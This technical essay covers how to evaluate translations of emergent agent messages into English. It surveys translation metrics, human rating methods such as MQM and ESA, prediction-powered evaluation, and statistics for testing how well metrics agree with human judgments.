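String overlap is a poor main metric when each message has only one reference, because the score depends too much on the reference writer's choice of words. MetricX without a source, or a language model that compares the translation with the reference, should handle paraphrases better. Neither has been properly tested on guessed references, and both will reward a translator for repeating a wrong reference.

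A sender that transmits vectors almost never sends the same one twice, so researchers have no natural way to collect many inputs for one message. They can group similar vectors and write a reference for each group, but the score then depends on how they drew the groups. Repeating the evaluation with coarser and finer groups is a useful check. If the ranking of translators changes, researchers can use one caption per input instead, which means accepting the input standard.

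When pictures are available, CLIP as a listener is a useful second metric because its errors come from a different source than those of the people who wrote the references. Without pictures, a program can often describe the situation in words. In the game with two cars at an intersection, it could write out each car's position and speed, and a language model could pick the situation that best fits the translation. Here too, the model's choices should be compared with a sample of human choices to check that it interprets the translations as people do.

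Interpreting the size of a score difference takes as much care as choosing the metric. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for an 80% chance that people also see a statistically significant difference in the same direction. The scores must differ by 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF and 0.017 for COMET-22. A BLEU difference of only 0.87 had an 80% chance of being statistically significant by BLEU's own scores, so a statistically significant improvement in BLEU can easily be too small for people to notice. These thresholds assume WMT's long segments and professional references. The necessary differences are probably larger with short captions and guessed references.

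## Collecting human judgments to test the metric against

Anyone who uses a WMT metric to compare short descriptions with guesses has to test it again on that material by asking people to rate a sample of the translations. The ratings need as much care as the metric, because agreement with poor ratings is weak evidence that a metric is good.

### Three ways to rate a translation

In *direct assessment* (DA), a judge reads the source or a reference, then the translation, and uses a slider to give a single score from 0 to 100 for how much of the meaning came across. Because some judges are harsher than others, organisers often subtract each judge's average from that judge's scores and divide by the judge's standard deviation. DA is quick and needs little training, but a score of 40 does not show what the judge objected to.

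*Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM) asks for errors instead of a score. The judge highlights each error and gives it a category, such as omission or grammar, and a severity. A major error could mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact. The penalty is usually

$$\text{penalty} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set these weights in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking stable with separating the systems. A minor punctuation error counts for only 0.1, and a translation that is hopelessly garbled or unrelated to the source counts for 25. That is also the worst possible score, because judges mark at most five errors per segment and five major errors total 25.

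A judge scoring "I don't speak Spanish!" as a translation of "Non parliamo italiano" might mark "Spanish" as a major error, "I" as a minor error and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error, for a penalty of 6.1. A judge who considers "I" instead of "we" a major error would give a penalty of 10.1.

*Error span annotation* (ESA) combines the two methods. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, describe these steps:

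1. The judge highlights every problem in the translation and labels it minor or major, without a category.
2. If the translation leaves something out, the judge adds a special tag, because there are no words to highlight.
3. With all the marks in view, the judge gives the translation an overall score from 0 to 100.

Marking errors makes the judge look closely at the translation before giving an overall score, which is the result. Using the judge's overall score avoids some oddities of the MQM formula. For example, one system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. The wrong verb also required the wrong auxiliary, so the judge marked two spans for one mistake, but could still give the sentence a reasonable 70.

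Kocmi and colleagues compared the methods on English–German translations by twelve machines and one human. ESA and a new round of MQM each ranked 94.9% of the pairs of translators in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign. A typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM, and ESA did not require MQM training. But annotators in the new MQM campaign found 0.53 errors per segment, while those in the earlier one found 3.37 in the same translations. Since absolute scores can differ this much between groups of annotators even when the rankings mostly agree, it makes little sense to compare average ratings from different projects.

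### Experts and crowd workers

In 2020, WMT had crowd workers rate Chinese-to-English translations by comparing them with a human reference. For English to German, researchers and translators compared the translations with the source. Freitag and colleagues took ten translations of each test set, including two human translations into English and three into German, and had professional translators rate them again with MQM.

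MQM ranked the translations very differently from the WMT ratings. One human translation into English was last of nine in the WMT ratings but second of ten with MQM. A paraphrased German reference rose from tenth to third. With MQM, every human translation ranked above every machine translation. The two human translations into English had average penalties of 3.43 and 3.62, compared with 5.03 for the best machine translation system.

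The researchers also collected ratings on a simple scale from 0 to 6, once from crowd workers and once from a separate group of professionals. Both groups saw the source. If one treats the MQM order as correct, the published rankings give these pairwise accuracies (counting a tie as an error):

| Ratings | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020 | 64% | 50% |
| Crowd workers, simple scale | 91% | 60% |
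| Professionals, simple scale | 98% | 98% |

The professionals reached almost the same order without marking any errors, so their expertise probably mattered more than the protocol. They had the advantage of three ratings per segment to the crowd's one, but the crowd workers also seemed reluctant to criticise. Their averages for English–German ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The WMT ratings had other problems. Fewer than one rating per segment passed quality control, and different systems were rated on different documents.

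Poor ratings also distort the choice of a metric. For English–German, the metrics' system-level agreement with human ratings (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.44 for the WMT ratings and 0.64 for MQM, and the ranking of the metrics changed completely. Most metrics agreed with the MQM scores better than the WMT raters did.

There are no professional translators of an agent protocol to hire, but crowd workers may be adequate judges for now. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies in favour of crowd ratings used older machine translation, and that their findings may not hold for better systems. Today's systems for translating agent messages probably make errors at least as crude as those of the older systems, and crowd workers can spot an error such as "bus" for "giraffe". Deciding whether "something round" or "something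 with a rim" fits a message better takes more practice. Judges could practise on a protocol that the researchers wrote themselves, where every message has a known meaning.

Freitag and colleagues also estimated that a ranking that agrees closely with the full data (τ of 0.9) needs 951 MQM ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. A fixed number of ratings gave a more reliable ranking when the ratings covered three consecutive sentences from each of many documents, and the same sentences for every system. For a protocol, this suggests rating many different messages instead of many rounds with the same few.

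### Later changes at WMT

WMT has since relied more on professionals. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators annotated its 2024 output with ESA. The 2025 task also used professional annotators, mostly with ESA (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

In the 2025 round, the ESA slider also had labels at 33 ("flawed") and 66 ("good"), and each translation got two independent judgments. The second judgment shows how hard the task is, and researchers can score it as if it were a metric to see how well a person would do. Lavie and colleagues also describe control items, a fixed set of translations that every annotator rated, so differences between annotators on these items can't come from easier or harder material. According to the organisers, these items work better than improvised attention checks.

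The ESA experiment used such attention checks. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense", and annotators scored the original higher in 86% of cases. This check would be nearly useless for agent messages, because anyone who reads English can spot the damage without looking at the evidence for the message's meaning. A control item for agent messages should be a fluent sentence that is wrong for the message, such as a translation of another message that differs in use.

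### Judging without bilinguals

In the simplest design, judges rate the translation against a guessed reference. DA, MQM and ESA can all be used this way without changes, and the judges need no pictures. Their ratings measure whether the translation means the same as the guess, which is enough to test whether a metric handles paraphrases properly. The ratings do not test adequacy, because the judges cannot tell when the guess itself is wrong.

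Judges can also rate the translation against the inputs. They might see ten pictures that triggered the message and ten that did not, and rate how well the English describes what sets the first ten apart. This measures whether the translation fits how the sender uses the message, and a wrong guess can't affect it. But the translation may influence what judges see. Someone who has just read "something with a rim" will look for rims and probably find them, even if the sender responds to roundness. Judges may also reject a correct translation that names a low-level property too subtle for them to notice.

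Alternatively, judges can take the sorting test with only the translation to go by, and pick the inputs that they think trigger the message. A convenient score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{triggering inputs picked}}{\text{all triggering inputs shown}} - \frac{\text{other inputs picked}}{\text{all other inputs shown}}$$

For "7 7 3", which stands for tyres, clocks and plates, the translation "something round" should score 1. "An object" leads a reader to pick everything, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. "A bicycle tyre" leads a reader to pick a third of the triggering inputs and no others, so it scores 0.33.

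Having judges pick pictures based on the translation measures whether a reader can predict the sender's behaviour from the English. It misses errors that don't change the choice. If the translator outputs "something round and a mouse" and none of the pictures contains a mouse, most judges will ignore the mouse and pick the round things. The task can also give a high score to a description that is right by accident, such as "something on a table" when the round things in the sample happen to be on tables. Including pictures that are near misses, such as a square box on a table, helps to expose this.

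Suppose that the guessed reference for "7 7 3" is "a wheel", which is wrong. The designs would then treat four translations roughly as follows:

| Translation | Rated against the guess | Rated against the inputs | Picking inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "something round" (correct) | marked down | accepted | accepted |
| "a bicycle tyre" | mostly accepted | caught | caught |
| "an object" | caught | caught only if judges also see other inputs | caught |
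| "something round and a mouse" | caught | caught | missed |

Picking seems the best main test because it has right answers and doesn't depend on how strict a judge is. A smaller set of ratings, in which judges compare translations with the inputs and mark errors, would catch most of the additions that picking misses.

Freitag and colleagues mention reading comprehension tests and gap-filling as other alternatives to adequacy ratings. In gap-filling, readers restore words removed from a reference, using the machine translation as a hint. With messages, the reference would have to be a guess, so gap-filling would have the same weakness as rating against that guess.

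### Which errors a judge can mark

MQM's categories assume a source that someone can read. Three of the accuracy categories still make sense for a message if one defines them by the inputs that trigger it:

| MQM category | Meaning for an agent message |
|---|---|
| Addition | The English rules out inputs that trigger the message: "a bicycle tyre" |
| Omission | The English allows inputs that do not trigger it: "an object" |
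| Mistranslation | The English does both: "something wooden", which excludes tyres and allows ladders |
| Inconsistent terminology | Applies only if a symbol has the same meaning in different messages, which researchers would have to show first |
| Grammar, spelling, punctuation, awkward style | Judges can mark these, but they concern only the English |
| Register, terminology that does not suit the context, formats for names, dates or currency | None, because the agents have no conventions of this kind to preserve |
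| Source error | None, because there is no rule of spelling or grammar that the sender could have broken |

The severities also need a new definition. A natural choice is to call an error major if it would lead a reader to pick different inputs. Counting a major error five times as much as a minor one is a convention from news translations, and there is no particular reason to keep it here. Researchers can repeat the calculation with major errors weighted 1 and 10 to see whether the ranking of translators changes.

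The mix of errors will probably also be different. In the 2021 ratings, mistranslations made up 33% of the errors in English–German and 42% in Chinese–English, while additions made up less than 2% in both. Human translators added more than the machines did, apparently to make the text read better. A translator that learned English from captions is much more likely to add things, because it has learned to produce a full caption however little the message contains. Reporting additions separately would be sensible, because a single total could hide them.

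### Correcting many metric scores with a few ratings

People can rate only a small part of a translator's output, so *prediction-powered evaluation* combines their ratings with metric scores for all of it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapted this method to compare two translation systems.

For each message *j*, let *d_j* be the human score of translator A minus that of translator B, and *f_j* the same difference in metric scores. People have rated *L* messages, and another *U* messages have only metric scores. The estimated difference between the translators is

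$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} d_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} f_j - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} f_j\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary average of the human ratings. The bracket shows whether, according to the metric, the rated messages happened to suit one translator better than the other messages did. The number λ determines how much to correct for this. If the metric gives A five points too many on every message, both averages in the bracket rise by five and the error cancels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is therefore unbiased however biased the metric is. The value that gives the smallest variance is

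$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d, f)}{(1 + L/U)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

which one estimates from the data.

Suppose people have rated 100 messages and the metric has scored another 900. On the rated messages, A leads by 4 points in the human ratings and by 5 in the metric. On the other 900, it leads by only 3 in the metric. If the human differences have a standard deviation of 20, the metric differences one of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.3, then

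$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{0.3 \times 20 \times 10}{(1 + 100/900) \times 10^2} = 0.54, \qquad \hat\delta = 4 + 0.54 \times (3 - 5) = 2.92$$

The rated messages happened to favor A somewhat, so the correction lowers A's estimated lead from 4 points to 2.9. The standard error also falls, but only from 2.00 to 1.92. Without the metric, people would have to rate 109 messages instead of 100 to get the same precision, so the metric saves about 8% of the work. A's original lead was two standard errors, just enough for statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but the corrected lead is only about 1.5 standard errors, which is not enough.

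In general, when *U* is much larger than *L*, the share of ratings saved is the square of the correlation between *d* and *f*. Gao and colleagues calculated it for every pair of systems in six WMT datasets, and averaged over the pairs:

| Dataset | Best metric | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
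| English–Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

The best metrics, versions of MetricX, COMET and COMETKiwi, saved less than a fifth of the human ratings, and BLEU saved almost none. A metric can rank whole systems well and still save few ratings, because the saving depends on how well it predicts differences on single texts.

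The stronger argument for the method is that metrics are unreliable by themselves. 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. With the human correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

People should rate both translators on the same messages. They also found that using different messages for each translator increased the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. Small samples also need a suitable significance test. In their simulations with only 20 rated texts, the usual Z-test found a difference where none existed in up to 12.3% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. It repeatedly swaps the scores of A and B on randomly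 chosen texts and checks how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one.

The rated messages must be a random sample of the messages the estimate covers. In 2025, WMT's annotators rated only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most between systems. This is a good way to find differences between translators, but combining such ratings with metric scores for the other messages would bias the estimate.

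The method saves little time on small protocols. At the ESA speed of 34 seconds per judgment, two judgments on each of the 355 messages in the largest protocol of the 2018 referential-game experiments would take less than seven hours per translator. Looking at sets of pictures would take longer, but probably not long enough for a 10% or 15% saving to matter much. The method is more useful when the translation depends on the round, or when the agents send vectors that rarely repeat.

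"Unbiased" here also means unbiased with respect to the human ratings. If judges rate translations against a guessed reference, they will overrate a translator that makes the same mistakes as the guessers, and the correction will reproduce that error. For messages, the human scores in the formula should therefore come from judges who pick inputs or at least see them.

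## Testing agreement with people, for whole translators and for single messages

Once people have rated a sample of the translations, researchers can check how well the metric's scores agree with the ratings. Different ways of measuring agreement can lead to opposite conclusions about the same metric.

### Measures for whole translators

Suppose that five translators of one protocol have these average scores:

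| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 20 |
| Metric score | 33 | 31 | 32 | 30 | 5 |

*Pearson correlation* measures how close the points come to a straight line. It runs from −1 (a falling line) to 1 (a rising line). With *h* for the human scores, *m* for the metric scores and bars for averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

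For the five translators, *r* is 0.99. Without E it is −0.8, so among the four good translators the metric mostly gives higher scores to the worse ones. E is so far below the others that its term alone makes up 80% of the numerator of *r*.

*Kendall's τ* uses only the order of the scores. When there are no ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. In the example, the metric ranks five of the ten pairs correctly, so the accuracy is 50% and τ is 0. Four of those five pairs include E, and without E the metric ranks one of the six remaining pairs correctly.

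Pairwise accuracy and τ ignore the size of a difference. The single point between A and B, which may be due to chance, counts as much as the 50 points between A and E. To deal with this, Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, introduced *soft pairwise accuracy*, which WMT adopted the same year:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|\big)$$

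Here *N* is the number of translators, and the two *p* values express how certain it is that translator *i* beats translator *j*, according to people (*h*) and to the metric (*m*). Each *p* value comes from a permutation test with 1,000 trials, and is the share of trials in which *i* leads by at least as much as it really did. A value near 0 means that *i* is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 that the two are level. The following invented pairs show how this changes the credit a metric gets:

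| People | Metric | Plain accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly better (0.01) | A clearly better (0.02) | 1 | 0.99 |
| A clearly better (0.01) | A barely ahead (0.40) | 1 | 0.61 |
| A barely ahead (0.49) | A clearly better (0.01) | 1 | 0.52 |
| A barely ahead (0.45) | B barely ahead (0.55) | 0 | 0.90 |

Plain accuracy can also take only a few different values. On English–German data from 2022, with 14 translation systems, it gave 21 metrics 11 different scores, while the soft version gave each metric a different score. Across six test sets, Thompson and colleagues found that the soft version raised the number of significant differences between metrics by 31%, and that its rankings of the metrics changed less when they left out some of the systems.

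Soft accuracy also has weaknesses. Statistical certainty grows with the number of messages, so on a very large test set a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. A metric that finds no difference between any two translators (*p* = 0.5 throughout) still scores at least 0.5, and close to 1 if people find no differences either.

### What went wrong at the system level

In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation by NIST, the US standards agency, people ranked one entry first and BLEU ranked it sixth. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared BLEU with human adequacy ratings for seven entries. The squared correlation was 0.14 with this entry and 0.87 without it. The other six entries were statistical systems that had learned from the same texts, and their developers had tuned most of them to BLEU. English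 speakers who knew no Arabic had produced the entry that people ranked first, by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. It contained good paraphrases, such as "will not attend" for "would boycott".

The researchers also tested whether BLEU underrated a fully automatic system of a different type. They compared Systran, which used hand-written rules, with a statistical system trained on so little text that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar ones, but not for comparing systems that work in radically different ways. Translators of agent messages can differ just as much, for example when one has learned from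 captions and another is a language model that describes the inputs that trigger each message.

In the NIST data, the unusual entry lowered the correlation and exposed a real weakness of BLEU. Outliers can also hide a weakness, as E does in the example. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, recalculated the Pearson correlations from WMT's 2019 test of metrics without the systems that people had rated far above or below the rest:

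| Metric | Language pair | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (learned) | English–German | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | English–German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 (reference-free) | English–German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU | English–Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| YiSi-2 (reference-free) | English–Russian | −0.77 | 0.13 |

For English–German, YiSi-2's entire correlation came from two of the 22 systems. For English–Russian, it gave one very bad system a high score, which alone made the correlation strongly negative.

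To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues use the median, because an extreme score barely affects it:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \text{median}(h)}{1.483 \times \text{median}\,|h - \text{median}(h)|}$$

They drop every system for which *z* is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the median is 71 and the median distance from it is 1, so E has a *z* of −34. An ordinary standard score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would be only −1.8, because E pulls the mean down and raises the standard deviation. The rule uses only human scores, so it never removes a translator just because the metric scored it wrongly. But a very bad translator that gets a high metric score is evidence against the metric, so it is best to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

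Correlations over a few systems are unstable even without outliers. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 on the top four, even though the two groups share three systems.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, argued that correlation is the wrong thing to measure anyway, because developers mostly use a metric to choose between two systems. Using 2.3 million human ratings collected at Microsoft, they measured how often each metric picked the system that people rated higher:

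| Pairs of systems | Number | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Significant difference in human ratings | 1,717 | 96.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Significant but not overwhelming (*p* from 0.001 to 0.05) | 541 | 90.6% | 75.0% | 74.3% |

All three metrics do well when the difference in quality is large. On the closer pairs in the last row, BLEU is wrong about a quarter of the time.

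COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1% when the researchers counted only the pairs whose COMET scores differed significantly. But this leaves the other pairs undecided, and people saw a significant difference in 17% of those.

A metric can distort its own test if it helps select the systems it is tested on. On 161 comparisons between successive versions of Microsoft's own systems, BLEU agreed with human raters 99.4% of the time, more than any other metric. On 246 comparisons with outside systems, it agreed 90.7% of the time, while COMET reached 98.4%. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new versions to send to human raters, so versions that people would have preferred but that scored lower on BLEU never entered the data. Kocmi and colleagues note that the Microsoft comparisons may also have been easy for every metric. Using chrF to choose which translators of a protocol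 to keep, and then testing chrF on those translators, risks the same distortion.

### Why single messages are harder

Suppose that one translator is truly better than another by *d*, and that the metric's score for each translation has an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*. If one averages over *n* messages, the probability of ranking the two translators correctly is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

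where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 is there because both translators' scores contain errors. If the metric also has a bias *b* in favour of the worse translator, *d* − *b* replaces *d*. The table uses a true difference of a tenth of the noise (*d* = 0.1*σ*), first without bias and then with a bias of twice that difference:

| Messages | Correct ranking, no bias | Correct ranking, bias of 0.2*σ* |
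|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 59% | 41% |
| 100 | 76% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% |

Without bias, the metric is almost useless on one message and almost always right over a thousand, although nothing about the metric has changed. With the bias, more messages make the wrong ranking nearly certain. The expected squared error of an estimate that averages the metric's score differences over *M* messages is

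$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{score difference})}{M}$$

The second term shrinks as *M* grows, but the first stays the same. Gao and colleagues point out that a comparison based only on metric scores usually has a tiny variance because metrics can easily score many outputs, which makes a biased result look precise. For agent messages, a likely source of bias is a guessed reference that shares one translator's mistakes.

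Adding more metrics does not reliably remove the bias. Mathur and colleagues compared the wrong decisions of five metrics across 1,362 pairs of systems. More than half of each metric's errors were common to all five, and BLEU shared 80% of its errors with TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference.

A single text's score can also be noisy because the metric is crude. Callison-Burch and colleagues took a translation of 18 words and punctuation marks in which ten adjacent pairs matched a reference translation. Cutting it at every pair that doesn't match gives eight pieces, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways without losing any matches. Most of these versions are gibberish, but they all get about the same BLEU score.

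Human ratings are noisy too, which limits how strongly a metric can correlate with them. If two people's ratings of single translations correlate at 0.4, and their errors are independent, then even a perfect metric would correlate with one person's ratings at only √0.4, or 0.63. With the average of five people's ratings, the limit rises to 0.88. A low segment-level correlation may therefore be due as much to noisy ratings as to a poor metric, so researchers should report how well the raters agreed.

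### Ties and the level of chance

Two translators often produce equally good English for the same message, so a segment-level measure needs a rule for counting ties. In the 2022 English–German data, 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, showed that versions of Kendall's τ treat ties so differently that one metric, GEMBA-GPT-4, ranked first of 18 by one version and fifteenth by another.

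Some versions of τ also leave out every sentence for which the metric gives all translations the same score. A metric can then raise its correlation by producing ties on the difficult sentences. When the researchers rounded the scores of one good metric to a few coarse values, its correlation improved a lot because hard cases were dropped from the calculation.

They proposed a form of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties:

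$$\text{acc} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \text{pairs tied by both people and metric}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

One calculates this accuracy separately for the translations of each source text, then averages over the texts. For a protocol, one would compare different translators' outputs for the same message. Suppose people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A metric that outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, or 93%. A metric that outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 misses all six ties and gets 60%. A version of τ that ignores ties in the human scores would give the second metric a perfect 1 and the first only 0.78.

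Learned metrics almost never give two different texts the same score, so they would lose credit for almost every tie in the human ratings. *Tie calibration* fixes this by treating scores that differ by less than a threshold as equal, and choosing the threshold that maximizes the metric's accuracy. The best threshold for one dataset may not suit another with a different share of ties. With only a few dozen rated messages, choosing the threshold on the same ratings used for testing could overstate the metric's accuracy, so it would be safer to choose it on half the ratings and test on the other half.

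When ties count, the level of chance is no longer 50%. If people tie a share *t* of the pairs, a metric that always predicts a tie scores *t*, and one that orders translations at random scores (1 − *t*)/2. The higher of the two is the score to beat:

| Data | Always a tie | Random order | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English–German | **0.534** | 0.233 | 0.605 |
| 2024, English–German | **0.429** | 0.286 | 0.542 |
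| 2025, average of 14 language pairs | 0.193 | **0.404** | 0.558 |

The 2025 figure for ties comes from a control metric in the results of Lavie and colleagues. The metric used only the source text, so it gave all translations of a passage the same score. On the 2024 data, BLEU scored 0.431, almost exactly the score for calling every pair a tie. An accuracy of 0.55 would have been decent in 2025 but hardly better than calling every pair a tie in 2022. A paper that reports this measure for a protocol should therefore give the share of human ties next to it.

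### Correlating the differences

Accuracy with ties still ignores the size of quality differences, so a metric loses as much for misordering two nearly equal translations as for ranking nonsense above a perfect one. The obvious alternative, a Pearson correlation over all single translations, rewards a metric for detecting which source texts are difficult. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) shows this with the 2024 data. Two control metrics that were given only the source or only the reference placed 13th and 15th out of 26, although neither can distinguish one translation of a text from another. Calculating a separate correlation for each text avoids this problem, but each correlation then uses very few translations. If all translations of a text are perfect except one with a trivial error, that translation becomes an extreme outlier.

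DiIanni and Deutsch instead take the differences between translations of the same text and pool them over all texts. With *Δh* and *Δm* for the human and metric differences within a pair, and each pair counted in both directions so that the averages are zero, the Pearson correlation becomes

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum \Delta h\, \Delta m}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta h)^2 \sum (\Delta m)^2}}$$

Suppose people put translator A ahead by 50 points on one message and behind by 1 point on another, while the metric puts A ahead on both, by 40 and 2 points. The metric ranks the translators correctly on one of the two messages, so its accuracy is 50%, but its PDP is 0.998 because it got the large difference right.

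There is no true ranking of metrics to check PDP against, so the researchers looked for signs that its results are sensible. On the 2023 English–German data, they entered two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. These ranked first and second by PDP, but fifth and eighth by accuracy with ties. The researchers also built artificial metrics that each detected one type of error perfectly. The PDP scores of these metrics correlated with the severity annotators had assigned to each error type (a rank correlation of 0.74, against 0.30 for accuracy).

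PDP is still a Pearson correlation, so a single extreme score can distort it. The risk is greater with 50 rated messages than with WMT's thousands of translations. It is sensible to plot the differences and to report accuracy with ties as well. If PDP and accuracy with ties rate a metric differently, the cause is probably a few messages with large differences.

### Finding the bad translations

A segment score can be tested by whether it agrees with ratings, or by whether it predicts failures when a program uses the translation. The near-zero correlations in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* came from three such uses: turning a question into a formal query, answering questions, and tracking what a user wants in a dialogue. One reason was that each task is sensitive to different errors. A wrong name can ruin a database query, for example, while clumsy grammar may have no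 effect. The paper therefore recommends that metrics predict types of error instead of a single score. The metrics may be somewhat better than these results suggest, because the programs that used the translations caused some of the failures and the tasks required exact answers.

A score can still be useful for deciding what people should check. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three language models translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Three stronger models then scored a sample of 3,000 translations using only the Pali text and the English translation. A panel of models labelled the bad translations in the sample with the help of a published human translation. The lowest-scoring tenth of the sample contained 81.6% of the major errors.

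This figure is probably too optimistic, because the same three models supplied both the scores and the labels, so they could repeat their own misreadings. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 translations. The lowest-scoring tenth of these, 50 translations, contained only 47.3% of the major errors. But the set deliberately included many errors, 91 of them major, so no method could have caught more than 55% of the major ones. A fairer comparison is the probability that a translation with a major error gets a worse score than one without. It was 0.97 with the models' labels and 0.92 with Metzger's. With weaker models as judges, it fell to 0.89 and 0.79.

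These judges can read Pali, but they can't read a protocol that agents invented. Metzger also tested signals that need much less knowledge of the language. One measured how rare and unformulaic the source passage was, and another measured how much a translation differed from the other two models' translations of the same passage. If people reviewed the fifth of translations ranked riskiest, they would find an estimated 49% of the major errors using rarity alone, 41% using distance from the other translations alone, and 61% using a weighted combination of signals. With the combination, they would find about 55% on passages that Metzger had not used to choose the weights. They would find 20% by checking the same number of translations at random. However, only 9% of the translations flagged by the combination had a major error.

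For agent messages, the equivalents of these two signals are how rarely agents send a message and how much several translators disagree about it. They can help decide which messages to look at first. But rarity doesn't show whether a particular translation is wrong, and comparing translators misses any mistake they share. Metzger also translated the English back into Pali and compared the result with the original, but this added little to the other signals. This check is even riskier for a protocol, because a translator trained by back-translation may have learned to recover the right message from the wrong English.

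Detecting errors gets harder as they become rarer. When Lavie and colleagues tested how well people and metrics detected translations rated below 10 out of 100, the second annotator's F1 score was 98% for English–Arabic, where such failures were common, but 13% for English–Russian, where automatic metrics scored no higher than 16%. If even trained people disagree about which few translations are terrible, a metric's list of them should not be treated as conclusive.

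### Consequences for protocols

WMT compares around 20 systems per language pair. A protocol may have three or four translators, and then a worthless metric can easily look good:

| Translators | Pairs | Chance that a random ranking is entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 6 | 4% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8% |

With four translators, a random ranking has a 17% chance of getting at least five of the six pairs right. A Pearson correlation over four translators has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Even a perfect result with three translators is therefore weak evidence.

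Twenty checkpoints of one translator, saved at different stages of its training, make 190 pairs, but those pairs are not independent tests. Translation quality usually rises during training, and so do many other things, such as how natural the English sounds and how closely the length matches a typical caption. A metric that measured only sentence length could therefore rank every pair correctly. The checkpoints also share their data and method, and probably many of their mistakes. They can show whether a metric follows the progress of one translator, which is the use of BLEU that Callison-Burch and colleagues approved of, but not whether it would rank a different kind of translator correctly.

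Testing a metric on deliberately damaged translators has a similar limitation. Replacing half of a translator's outputs with translations of other messages creates a version that must be worse, and a metric that doesn't score it lower is useless. But the damaged version is an outlier like E, so a metric that passes this test may still fail to rank the intact translators correctly.

Training several protocols is a better source of independent comparisons. Researchers can run the same game from ten random starting points, train translators A and B on each protocol, and check whether the metric picks the translator that people rate higher. A metric that guessed would have a 1% chance of being right in at least nine of the ten protocols, and a 5.5% chance of being right in at least eight. This calculation assumes that people's choice varies. If they rate A higher in all ten protocols, a metric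 that rewards A's style will get all ten right. The comparisons should therefore include several kinds of translator and have different winners.

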